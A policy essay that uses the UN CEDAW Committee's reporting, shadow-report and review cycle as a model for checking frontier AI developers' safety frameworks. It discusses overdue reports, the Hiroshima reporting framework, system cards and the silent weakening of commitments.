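# The CEDAW reporting system as a model for verifying frontier AI safety commitments

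## The women's rights treaty, its committee and the promises AI developers have made

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) is a United Nations treaty under which governments promise to end discrimination against women and to report every few years on their progress. A committee of 23 experts reads those reports, hears from women's organisations, questions each government in public and publishes findings that it has no power to enforce. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to act in stated ways if they find them. Like governments under the treaty, they mostly report on themselves. The treaty system is a possible model for checking these promises because it has run for more than four decades, long enough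 to show what self-reporting under outside review can establish.

### What the treaty asks of governments

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty on 18 December 1979, and it entered into force on 3 September 1981 (*Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women*, 1979). Its sixteen substantive articles cover nationality, legal status, education, health, employment, family life and participation in politics. According to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, States that ratify it agree to take all appropriate measures to improve the position of women, including changing customs and prejudices as well as laws.

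That last duty shapes the system of review. According to a United Nations fact sheet on the Committee, gender-neutral laws alone do not satisfy the Convention, because women must be able to enjoy their rights in practice. A government therefore cannot meet its obligation by pointing to its constitution. Reviewers have to examine how women in the country actually live and whether the government's measures were "appropriate", a word the treaty leaves open to interpretation.

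IWRAW Asia Pacific's *State and Non-State Parties to CEDAW*, a list kept by a women's rights organisation, counted 189 parties in April 2022. South Sudan was the latest to ratify, in 2015. The non-parties were Iran, Somalia, Sudan, the Holy See, three small Pacific states and the United States. The United States signed in 1980, but the Senate has never approved ratification, which the American Civil Liberties Union complained about in *U.S. Still Absent From Women's Rights Treaty 30 Years After Its Adoption*. A signature alone does not start the reporting duty, so the country that is home to most frontier developers has never gone through a CEDAW review, although it has reported to other UN committees, such as those on torture and racial discrimination. This is no legal obstacle to borrowing the design for AI, because CEDAW binds governments and companies would not answer to its Committee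 even if the United States ratified.

### Who sits on the Committee

The states that are party to the treaty elect the committee that reviews their compliance. Each party may nominate one of its nationals, and the parties vote by secret ballot at a meeting held in New York every two years. Members serve four-year terms, with about half the seats up for election each time. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *CEDAW Elections Guide 2024* (2024) adds that nominations should follow the Addis Ababa guidelines, which say that members of UN treaty bodies act in their personal capacity and stay independent of the State that nominated them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law also mentions fair geographic spread and representation of the world's principal legal systems as criteria.

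In the 2014 election, voters chose among 18 candidates for 12 seats, according to a United Nations notice of the result. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Results of the CEDAW Elections 2024* reports that 188 States parties voted to fill 11 seats in June 2024. The members' independence depends on the guidelines and on their own conduct, because the States under review control both nomination and re-election. But no single State picks its own reviewers, whereas a company that hires its own auditor does.

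### The review cycle

Under article 18 of the Convention, as set out in the CEDAW Committee's reporting guidance, a State must submit its first report within one year of the Convention's entry into force for that State, then one every four years and whenever the Committee asks for one.

1. Questions. A working group of Committee members sends the State a list of issues, drawing on information from UN bodies, national human rights institutions and non-governmental organisations.
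2. State report. The government gives its own account of how it carries out the treaty.
3. Shadow reports. Non-governmental organisations send the Committee reports that add to the government's account or contradict it.
4. Public dialogue. Government officials present their report and answer the members' questions in an open session.
5. Concluding observations. The Committee publishes its concerns and recommendations, which do not formally bind the State.
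6. Follow-up. The State reports back on selected recommendations before its next full report falls due.

The State's report and the Committee's questions can come in either order. Under the older procedure, the State reports first and the Committee then asks questions about the report. Under the simplified procedure, the Committee sends its questions first and the State's report consists largely of answers. Both procedures remain in use. A record of one CEDAW Committee working group meeting lists questions on reports that Belize and Chad had already submitted, alongside questions for States that had yet to report. In drawing up its questions, the group paid particular attention to what each State had done about the recommendations from its previous review, so a government that ignored a recommendation can expect to be asked about it some years later.

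Shadow reports give the Committee an account to compare with the government's own. Any organisation with credible information may write one to correct a fact, flag a misleading passage or supply what the government left out. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library notes that the treaty bodies consider a shadow report only as part of their review of the State concerned, so the timing of outside criticism depends on the schedule for official reports.

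A separate agreement, the Optional Protocol, adds two procedures for States that accept it. Women may bring individual complaints once they have exhausted domestic remedies, and the Committee may open an inquiry into grave or systematic violations.

### What AI developers have promised

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by developers about how they will find and control severe risks from their models. The usual examples are help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Some commitments came out of meetings with governments, others are company policies, and a growing share now has the force of law.

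- July 2023: seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have models tested internally and externally before release and to report publicly on what the models can do.
- September 2023 onwards: companies began to publish safety frameworks, policies that name the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The nonprofit evaluator METR proposed the idea that year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
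- October 2023: the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, voluntary guidance for organisations developing advanced AI, to which the OECD later attached a reporting framework.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, puts the number of signatories at 20.
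- July 2025: the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies choose whether to sign, but signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.
- September 2025 to July 2026: California, New York and Illinois enacted laws that require large frontier developers to publish frameworks.

Twelve companies now have a safety framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, NAVER, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Nine are American or have an American parent. METR also names the Seoul signatories that had not kept the promise when it compiled the list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs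 on its devices. The total has not changed since. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers alter these documents, both counted twelve.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk summarizes it as requiring large developers to implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework also breaks the law. Illinois also requires annual audits by independent third parties, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from the other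 two states. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 as well, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates its framework and audit duties to 1 January 2028.

The major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, according to the California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025), but it legislated because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of the law for the Carnegie Endowment, says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold most of the technical expertise. In return, public bodies gain the power to check what the companies say.

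CEDAW involves a similar bargain with governments, but all 189 parties answer to the same text. A State may enter reservations to particular articles when it joins, but it cannot rewrite the treaty on its own. A frontier developer writes its own framework and can revise it at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A reviewer who finds that a developer has kept its commitments must therefore also identify which version it kept.

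Whether governments should take over the drafting is disputed. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The Governor of California's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published recommendations in November that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Those recommendations are not yet law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft federal bill that would override the state laws and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models.

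### Three kinds of claim

Verifying a promise means testing it against evidence, preferably evidence that the party making the promise did not select. The difficulty depends on the kind of claim the developer is making, and a single safety framework usually contains very different kinds of claims.

A publication claim states that a promised document or disclosure exists and is complete. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a simple one: the company will publish a changelog, with justifications, within thirty days of any material update. Anyone with a web browser can see whether a changelog has appeared. Completeness is another matter. Zhu found that the changelog described four versions of the document between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal that hosts it. Readers could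 see what Anthropic said it had changed and had no way to compare that with the originals. (For the Responsible Scaling Policy itself, Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2.)

Developers' accounts of their framework revisions are often incomplete. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and checked whether the developer's account of each revision would have alerted a reader to each material change. The share of changes that went unannounced was 64% by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one, which gives credit for merely naming the commitment or its general class. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left out weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52% by the strict standard). The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language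 model did the first round of coding and no person other than Zhu coded independently. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is harder to dismiss, since it appeared within seven of the eight pairs that allowed the comparison.

A process claim states that the developer followed its own procedure. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. To check whether the group met, saw the full evidence and reported before the release, an outsider would need internal records or staff testimony. Checking is also easier if the procedure is clear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that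 these sometimes lacked clear decision authority. Records cannot show that the wrong person made a decision if the framework does not specify who should make it.

Governments reporting under CEDAW also make claims about process. In its reporting guidance, the Committee asks them to prepare their reports in a participatory way. A government may well write that it consulted women's organisations, and those organisations know whether it did.

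A model claim is about what an AI system can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. The same OpenAI framework sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, which a model reaches if it could give people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI makes a model claim when it concludes that a model falls below this threshold. Records showing that the company ran every test it promised, on schedule and with the right signatures, would not prove the claim, because the tests may have missed what the model can do.

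Shadow reports work for CEDAW largely because women affected by a policy can describe its effects, even if their government reports otherwise. Before a new AI model is released, few people outside the company can do the same. A reviewer who wants to contradict a claim about the model will generally need technical access, which means being able to test the model, inspect its internals, or consult the records and staff behind it.

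## What governments and AI developers report about themselves

A reviewer without technical access has to start with what the party under review reports about itself. The Committee gives governments an outline for their reports and, increasingly, a list of questions for each country. Frontier developers have had much more freedom to decide what their reports cover.

### What a State report contains

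CEDAW was the first women's rights treaty, apart from some labour conventions, to require its parties to report on themselves (Creamer and Simmons 2019, *The Proof Is in the Process*). Article 18 is broadly worded and requires each State to describe the measures it has adopted to give effect to the Convention and the progress it has made. A State may also report "factors and difficulties" that have held it back, in which case the Committee asks it to explain their extent, the reasons for them and the steps taken to overcome them.

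CEDAW's *Guidance note for States parties for the preparation of reports* (2019) sets out in detail what a State should report. The State goes through the Convention article by article, covering the legal framework, its enforcement and the relevant data for each. On the general duty to end discrimination, for example, the government should state whether its constitution guarantees equality and whether women can enforce that guarantee in law. It should also describe the courts' resources and women's access to legal aid, and give the number of sex discrimination complaints women have brought to the national human rights commission, the number investigated, the outcomes and the average length of an investigation.

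This layout makes some omissions easy to see. If a government describes an admirable law but omits the complaint figures, a reader knows where they should have been. The Committee also asks about matters a government might prefer to leave out. For example, in the part on violence against women, a State should report whether it has cut spending significantly in the name of austerity. From the second report onwards, it must also address the concerns and recommendations in the Committee's previous concluding observations.

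Reports are also limited in length, to 31,800 words for the first and 21,200 for each later one, with a separate allowance of 42,400 words for a core document of background information (United Nations, 2015). Governments can add little in annexes, because the Committee accepts only a few, does not have them translated and expects the report to make sense without them. None of these rules ensures that the figures in a report are accurate. The government still compiles them, and a country with poor statistics will have little to enter under the data headings, however honest its officials are.

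### When the questions come first

The UN's Committee against Torture introduced the simplified procedure, in which a State's report consists of answers to questions, in 2007. In July 2014, the CEDAW Committee decided to offer it too. After a pilot phase, the CEDAW Committee stopped accepting new requests from States until it had assessed whether the procedure worked. It has since made the procedure its standard one in decision 82/III, according to the United Nations' *Respect par les États parties de leurs obligations* (2024).

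When the chairs of the UN treaty bodies agreed to make the simplified procedure the default for periodic reports, they let States opt out (United Nations, 2022). The Bahamas told the CEDAW Committee that it would report in the traditional way, and the working group dropped its planned list of questions. In TB-Net's joint statement *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), a group of non-governmental organisations warned in June 2026 that some treaty bodies were also opting out of the default, but did not name them.

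The main benefit of sending questions before the report is that a government answers a limited set of them instead of working through every article of the Convention, and the Committee receives information on the points it considers most important. Under the traditional procedure, the Committee had already limited its lists to 20 questions, although some ran to 24 paragraphs. The UN General Assembly encouraged a similar cap for lists sent before the report. Sending the questions first also makes it harder for a government to fill its report with its successes, because a reader can compare each answer with its question.

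The United Nations' *Simplified reporting procedure* (2019) describes the procedure's drawbacks. Committees and their staff do considerably more work when they write a list of questions before receiving a report, and the formula that allocates their resources counted only reports received. Information may go out of date between the questions and the review. The lists also do not cover every issue, so the note recommends that committee members remain free to raise new matters in the dialogue and explain to the State why.

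That last problem matters most for AI. A committee can only ask about what it already suspects, so a government that knows of a problem nobody has raised can answer every question truthfully without mentioning it. The CEDAW committee can draw on years of earlier reviews and the accounts of women's organisations when it chooses its questions. A body questioning an AI developer about a new model would know much less, and the most important risk might be one that only the developer's staff had seen. The full traditional report gives some protection because its outline covers the whole treaty. For AI, it would make sense to keep a standing outline for a developer's first report and for each substantially new kind of model, and to use tailored questions in between.

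The Committee has tried to speed up the procedure. UN Geneva (2026) reported in February that the Committee had prepared decisions on adopting its lists of questions between sessions. A review body for AI would need similar flexibility from the start, because a developer can release several models in the time a State takes to prepare one report.

### Whether reports improve with practice

Reports can arrive on schedule and follow the outline but still be evasive, so researchers who study their quality have to read and grade them. Creamer and Simmons did this in earlier work on the Convention against Torture and found that reports had improved over time among the States that submitted them. This is encouraging for a system with no penalties, but the finding does not cover States that never report.

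States with effective governments are also more likely to report. Creamer and Simmons cite 2010 research by LeBlanc, Huibregtse and Meister that found this association to be strong for four human rights treaties, including CEDAW. A report requires ministries that collect data and officials with time to assemble it. Creamer and Simmons think building that capacity is one way reporting can improve human rights, but the quality of a government's reports does not show whether reporting has changed the government.

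Large AI companies have the staff to write a good report, so their difficulty is more likely to be candour. Creamer and Simmons observe that lighter penalties for businesses that report their own wrongdoing are useful if those businesses can expect worse treatment when someone else discovers it. CEDAW has no such arrangement, but a government that admits a failure to the Committee risks only criticism. A frontier developer in New York will soon be legally required to follow its own framework, so an admission that it did not could become evidence against it. Lawmakers who want frank reports may have to treat failures that developers disclose more leniently than those they conceal.

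### The Hiroshima reports

The closest AI counterpart to the State report is the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 governments asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor voluntary adoption of the code. The resulting framework, launched on 7 February 2025, is a common questionnaire. The first version had sections on identifying risks; managing risks and securing systems; reporting publicly on models; internal governance and incidents; marking AI-generated content; safety research; and wider benefits to society. Its first question was about how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks.

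Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, they included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, large Japanese technology companies, and several much smaller participants, such as Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. Six more organisations, including Amazon, filed later that year, bringing the first-round total to 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

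Version 2.0 followed in May 2026. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications on them or only deploy them, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. The OECD said in a press release that the revision extends the framework beyond large model developers, particularly to small and medium enterprises. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year but does not require it.

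By 19 November 2026, the OECD's table of submissions held 35 reports filed since the launch of version 2.0. Thirteen of the original 19 organisations appear again by name, and an entry from an American organisation whose name is missing is probably Google's. AI21 Labs, KYP.ai, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Palo Alto Research had not updated their reports. Ten of the new reports came from France, which had none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched the new version in Paris, so government encouragement may well have led organisations to report.

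Pledges to report did not reliably predict which organisations would do so. The OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, but only about twenty of them had a report in the table six months later. Mistral AI and Amazon were among those missing, although Amazon's 2025 report remains available. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but did file a report.

Participation is weakest among the developers whose reports would be most useful for checking frontier safety commitments. Only six of the twelve companies with a published safety framework have ever submitted a Hiroshima report: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, NAVER and G42 have not, and neither has the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Most of the newcomers use or adapt models rather than build the most capable ones, so the growing total is a poor measure of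 participation by frontier developers. RATP, for example, runs public transport in Paris and has made no promises about models that could help to build weapons.

The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication, and that the organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy. Recognition under the scheme's brand does not certify that an organisation complies with the code. The reports are therefore evidence of what a company said on a particular date, which others can later compare with the company's conduct. Unlike the CEDAW Committee, the OECD holds no public session where it can question a company about a vague answer, and it does not publish its own findings on individual companies.

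### System cards, risk reports and model reports

Developers give far more technical detail in their own documents. A system card is a report that a company releases with a new model, usually describing the tests it ran for dangerous capabilities, the results and the safeguards it added. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran to more than 200 pages, several times the length the UN allows for a periodic State report. But each company chooses which tests to run, how to describe the results and what to leave out, so different companies' cards are often hard to compare.

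A developer may also decide that a model does not need a system card. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. That may have been a reasonable judgement about the risk, but under CEDAW a government cannot skip a report because little has changed for women since the last one.

In 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers the company's models might pose, the measures against them and the company's overall assessment of the remaining risk. Because the reports cover the company as a whole rather than a single model, readers can follow the same argument from one edition to the next, which makes them more like State reports. The reports contain redactions, so outside review with access to the full text, such as METR's, is more important.

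Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must send the AI Office a model report before they place a new model with systemic risk on the European market. In it, a company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how much safety margin remains and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The full report is confidential, and the code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

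| Document | Who decides what it must cover | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAW State report | The Committee, under the treaty | Within one year of joining, then about every four years | Anyone |
| Hiroshima report | The OECD, at the G7's request | No deadline; annual updates invited | Anyone |
| System card | The developer | Usually when a new model comes out | Anyone |
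| Anthropic risk report | Anthropic | Every three to six months | Anyone, with redactions |
| California transparency report | The state legislature | When a new frontier model comes out | Anyone, with redactions |
| EU model report | The code of practice | Before the model enters the EU market, with later updates | The AI Office |

Confidentiality lets a company tell a regulator exactly how a test for biological weapons knowledge worked without giving the same information to someone who wants to build such a weapon. But CEDAW's method depends on publication, because a women's organisation can contradict a State report only if it has read it. A researcher who has evidence against a claim in a confidential model report may never learn that the company made the claim. The EU has in effect given up some outside criticism in return for fuller disclosure to the AI Office, which is worthwhile only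 if the Office has enough experts to read the reports critically.

### Fixed standards and revisable ones

The EU and California now decide many of the questions that developers must answer, but companies still largely control what counts as a good enough answer. Under the EU code, a signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. California requires a framework that covers certain subjects but leaves the thresholds to the developer.

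Governments under CEDAW have less room, although they can enter reservations, which declare that a State does not accept a particular provision or accepts it only in part. Article 28 forbids reservations that are incompatible with the object and purpose of the Convention, but it does not specify who decides whether one is. Some reservations are sweeping, such as Saudi Arabia's declaration that it is not bound by any term that conflicts with the norms of Islamic law. Other governments have objected to reservations of this kind, and the Committee regularly urges States to narrow or withdraw them.

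Reservations make the treaty's standard less uniform than its single text suggests. But a reservation is a public, dated exception to a text that stays in place, which may not be true of a company's revision to its safety commitments. Anyone can compare the article with the exception, and a State that does badly in one review is held to the same article in the next.

Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 shows how different a developer's position is. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept pace. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to delay development, but only if it judges that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe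 is significant.

One reason Anthropic gave was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It added that tests often cannot show clearly whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors racing ahead.

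Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told the same magazine that he understood the reasoning but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm. The argument from competition has a further difficulty, because rivals were already racing in 2023 and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer. If the developer backs away from the promise once that harm becomes clear, outsiders have reason to trust its next promise less.

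Anthropic's revision of its policy introduced regular risk reports and provided for outside review of some of them, so the public now receives more information about the company's reasoning than before. The revision also weakened the standard for judging those reports. A reviewer who used only the current policy would record no breach if Anthropic continued training in circumstances that would have required a pause under the old one.

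CEDAW suggests a partial remedy that needs no new treaty. Reviewers could judge a company against the framework in force when it made each decision, and ask it to list every commitment it has since weakened, much as the Committee asks States to justify their reservations. They could also judge companies against a text that no single company can edit. The Seoul commitments are one candidate, although they let each company define its own thresholds.

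### An illustration: five questions about one Seoul commitment

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached them. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. A committee modelled on CEDAW's might turn that commitment into a list of issues. The questions below are illustrative, and no official body has sent them to a company.

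1. Please list the risk thresholds in force on the date of each model release in the past twelve months, and identify the version of the safety framework that contained them.
2. For each threshold, please state how close the model came to it, which tests support that conclusion and how far the result might understate the model's abilities.
3. Since May 2024, has the company delayed, restricted or cancelled any training run or release because of a threshold? Please give the dates and the position of the person who made each decision.
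4. Please identify any revision of the framework that removed or loosened a duty to stop development or deployment, and explain how the revised text remains consistent with the Seoul commitment.
5. Under what conditions would the company now decide not to develop or deploy a model, and whom outside the company would it inform?

Anyone with access to the old versions of the framework could check most of the answers to the first and fourth questions. The answer to the third would be a process claim that is hard to check from outside, since a cancelled training run may leave no public trace. The answer to the fifth would be a new promise for the next review to follow up. Only the answer to the second would be a model claim, which a reviewer could not confirm without technical access.

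The list also has the kind of gap that the simplified procedure can create. Its questions cover thresholds at the time of release, so a company could fully answer every question without describing the risks of a powerful model it uses only internally.

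## Late reports and reports waiting to be reviewed

A CEDAW review can stall because the government has not submitted its report or because the Committee has not had time to review it. The UN calls a report overdue when the government has missed the deadline and still not submitted it. Submitted reports awaiting review make up the backlog. The remedies for these two delays conflict, because more pressure on governments to report would reduce the number of overdue reports but lengthen the backlog.

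### From 236 overdue reports to eight

On 15 March 2000, when the treaty had 164 parties, governments owed the Committee 236 reports, according to the United Nations' *Status of the International Human Rights Instruments* (2000). By the end of 2023, United Nations figures showed eight overdue reports among 189 parties, or 4.2%, compared with 46% for the treaty against racial discrimination and 47% for the one against torture. In 2025, ten States had overdue CEDAW reports, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls*.

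The totals for 2000 and 2023 count overdue reports differently. The 2000 table counts every missed report, so a State that had missed five adds five to the total, while the 2023 figures count at most one overdue periodic report per State under each treaty. The fall is still very large if we count States instead of reports. In March 2000, 123 of 164 parties (75%) owed at least one CEDAW report, compared with eight of 189 (4%) at the end of 2023. Nearly half of the 236 reports overdue in 2000 (113) were additional reports owed by the same States.

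Some of the worst cases improved. In 2000, eight States owed five reports each, as many as a country would owe if it had joined in the early 1980s and never reported. Cape Verde was one of the eight, and Angola and Togo owed four each. All three were on the Committee's timetable for review in October 2026. By the end of 2023, the UN listed no State as owing its first CEDAW report.

However, governments cleared a good part of the backlog by combining overdue reports instead of writing each one. The Committee began inviting States to do this around 2000. Brazil had four overdue reports in March 2000 and covered them, along with a fifth that fell due later, in one document that the Committee reviewed in 2003. Bhutan covered six reporting periods in the same way. This was a sensible policy, since nobody needed a separate report on, for example, Bhutanese policy in 1986.

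The Committee also warned governments with long-overdue reports that it would review them even if they sent nothing, and in 2009 it reviewed Dominica without a report. In such a review, the members rely on information from UN agencies, non-governmental organisations and public records. The threat probably matters more than the few reviews that have taken place, because a government that expects a public discussion of its record has a reason to give its own account. In 2014, the UN General Assembly also set up a programme to train officials in treaty reporting, which is most useful to small States with few staff. No one has measured how much each of these changes contributed.

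### Deadlines that move

Part of the remaining fall comes from the deadlines. The United Nations says in its note on the 2023 figures that it used the original due dates, but it warns of possible discrepancies for States that received new dates under the simplified procedure or that a committee was examining without a report. A comparison of the main treaties suggests that these discrepancies matter.

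| Treaty | Overdue reports as a share of parties, end of 2023 | Status of the simplified procedure at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against women (CEDAW) | 4.2% | Default |
| Civil and political rights | 11.6% | Default |
| Migrant workers | 13.6% | Default |
| Persons with disabilities | 21.7% | On request, for periodic reports only |
| Rights of the child | 31.6% | Default from the following day |
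| Racial discrimination | 46.1% | Open to every State since August 2023 |
| Torture | 46.8% | Optional, but widely used |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 47.3% | Default agreed, but awaiting a calendar and money |

The three treaties with the lowest shares are the three whose committees had already made the simplified procedure their default. The sample is small and the treaties differ in other ways, so the pattern proves little by itself. The torture committee's high figure also shows that a committee can use the procedure widely and still have a large share of states with overdue reports.

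Comparing the number of reports due with the number the Committee can review gives stronger evidence. The Committee normally holds three sessions a year and reviews about eight States at each, or about 24 a year. OHCHR's *Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women Opens its Eighty-Second Session*, for example, lists eight States. If 189 States reported every four years, about 47 reports would arrive annually and the backlog would grow by 23 a year. If States waited for their last review before writing the next report, about half of them would be overdue at any time. Neither has happened, so governments must be submitting far fewer reports than article 18 of the Convention implies.

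States are also submitting fewer reports than a four-year cycle would produce. When the Committee met in February 2026, its chairperson, Nahla Haidar, named seven States that had submitted periodic reports since the previous session about seven months earlier (UN Geneva, *Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women Opens Ninety-Second Session*). In 2023, States submitted 97 reports under all the UN human rights treaties combined, only about twice what CEDAW alone would receive if every State reported every four years.

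The gap exists because the Committee often no longer sets a due date in its concluding observations. It used to name the month in which the next report was due. In many recent observations, it says it will set the date later, once it has adopted its questions and under a future calendar based on an eight-year cycle. A government cannot be late until it has received those questions. Having only eight reports overdue by the dates the Committee sets is a real achievement, but it does not show that nearly every State reports every four years.

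Follow-up reports on selected recommendations are a better guide to punctuality because their deadlines are short and specific. Four of the ten that the Committee was due to consider in February 2026 had arrived on time. Bhutan's was a month late, Costa Rica's and Tunisia's were more than two months late, Hungary's and Ukraine's five months, and Honduras's six. The Committee also planned to send reminders to twelve other States, including China, France and Spain. Most of these governments have enough staff to write a few pages on time.

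### The backlog and the cancelled sessions

In May 2025, the Committee had 33 reports waiting for review, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific. It then cancelled its October session because the UN was short of cash. Eight countries that had expected a review that month, including Argentina, Iraq and the Netherlands, had theirs in February 2026 instead. Panafrican News Agency reported that the February session ended with findings on all eight. The Committee then lost its summer session too.

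*UNGA81* (2026), a November article by the non-governmental organisation International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), reports that the UN cancelled about 40% of the treaty bodies' scheduled meeting time in 2026. The cancellations postponed 51 State reviews and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors civil and political rights, lost an entire session for the second year running. The Committee on the Rights of the Child reviewed 15 States, down from 24 in 2024.

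For CEDAW, ISHR gives a backlog of 31 reports and, citing the chairs of the treaty bodies, "only eight State dialogues conducted". The second figure is too low for the whole year, because the Committee did meet in October 2026. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *93rd CEDAW Session* lists eight more States scheduled for that session: Angola, Cabo Verde, the Cook Islands, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Paraguay and Togo. According to Human Rights Watch's *Kazakhstan Women Need Action on Domestic Violence* (2026), Kazakhstan promised at its review on 6 October to make domestic violence a separate crime. A week later, Nyokabi described Kenya's review as under way in *United Nations (UN) review of Kenya highlights urgent need*. On 2 November, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP covered the Committee's findings on Angola in *Gravidez na adolescência atinge 42,5% nas áreas rurais de Angola diz ONU* (2026).

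If all eight reviews went ahead as planned, the Committee completed sixteen in 2026. That total also fits better with the chairs' statement that the Committee lost more than a third of its meeting time, since cancelling one session out of three would explain most of that loss. The chairs usually address the General Assembly in October, so they probably counted only the February session. If their backlog figure was equally old, the October reviews would have reduced the backlog to about 23, not counting any new reports.

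The difference between eight and sixteen matters when it is turned into a cycle.

| Reviews a year | What the figure represents | Years needed to review all 189 States |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | The number a four-year cycle requires | 4.0 |
| 24 | A normal year of three sessions | 7.9 |
| 16 | Two sessions, as in 2026 | 11.8 |
| 8 | One session | 23.6 |

Even at the Committee's normal pace, countries would wait about eight years between reviews, twice the interval in the treaty. The cash shortage made this problem worse. At the 2026 pace the wait would be nearly 12 years, and if the Committee met only once a year it would be almost 24. Other committees face similar intervals. The chairs said that clearing the backlog across the whole system would now take almost four years, compared with two in 2023, and that gaps between reviews could reach 14 years.

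The CEDAW backlog went from 33 reports to 31 while the Committee was losing sessions. It may have stayed stable because fewer reports were coming in. A UN official told the Committee in February that the treaty bodies had received fewer reports in 2025. The wait also depends on how many reports the Committee reviews each year. With 24 reviews a year, a government at the back of a queue of 31 would wait about sixteen months, and with sixteen reviews a year it would wait nearly two years. By then, its report could describe the country as it was before the last election.

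### Late safety documents from AI developers

AI developers have a much shorter record, but they have already missed deadlines. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR listed six of the twenty signatories (30%) as having broken that promise, a much worse rate than CEDAW's 4%. The six frameworks are now almost 22 months overdue.

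Elon Musk's company xAI did publish a framework, but more than three months late. It released a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and said a revised version would follow within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that the deadline, 10 May, had passed without any acknowledgement on the company's official channels. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August 2025. It had released a major new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, but did not publish the model's safety documentation until 20 August. A reviewer who checked only whether the documents existed at the end of August would have found both and missed the six weeks in which people used the model without them.

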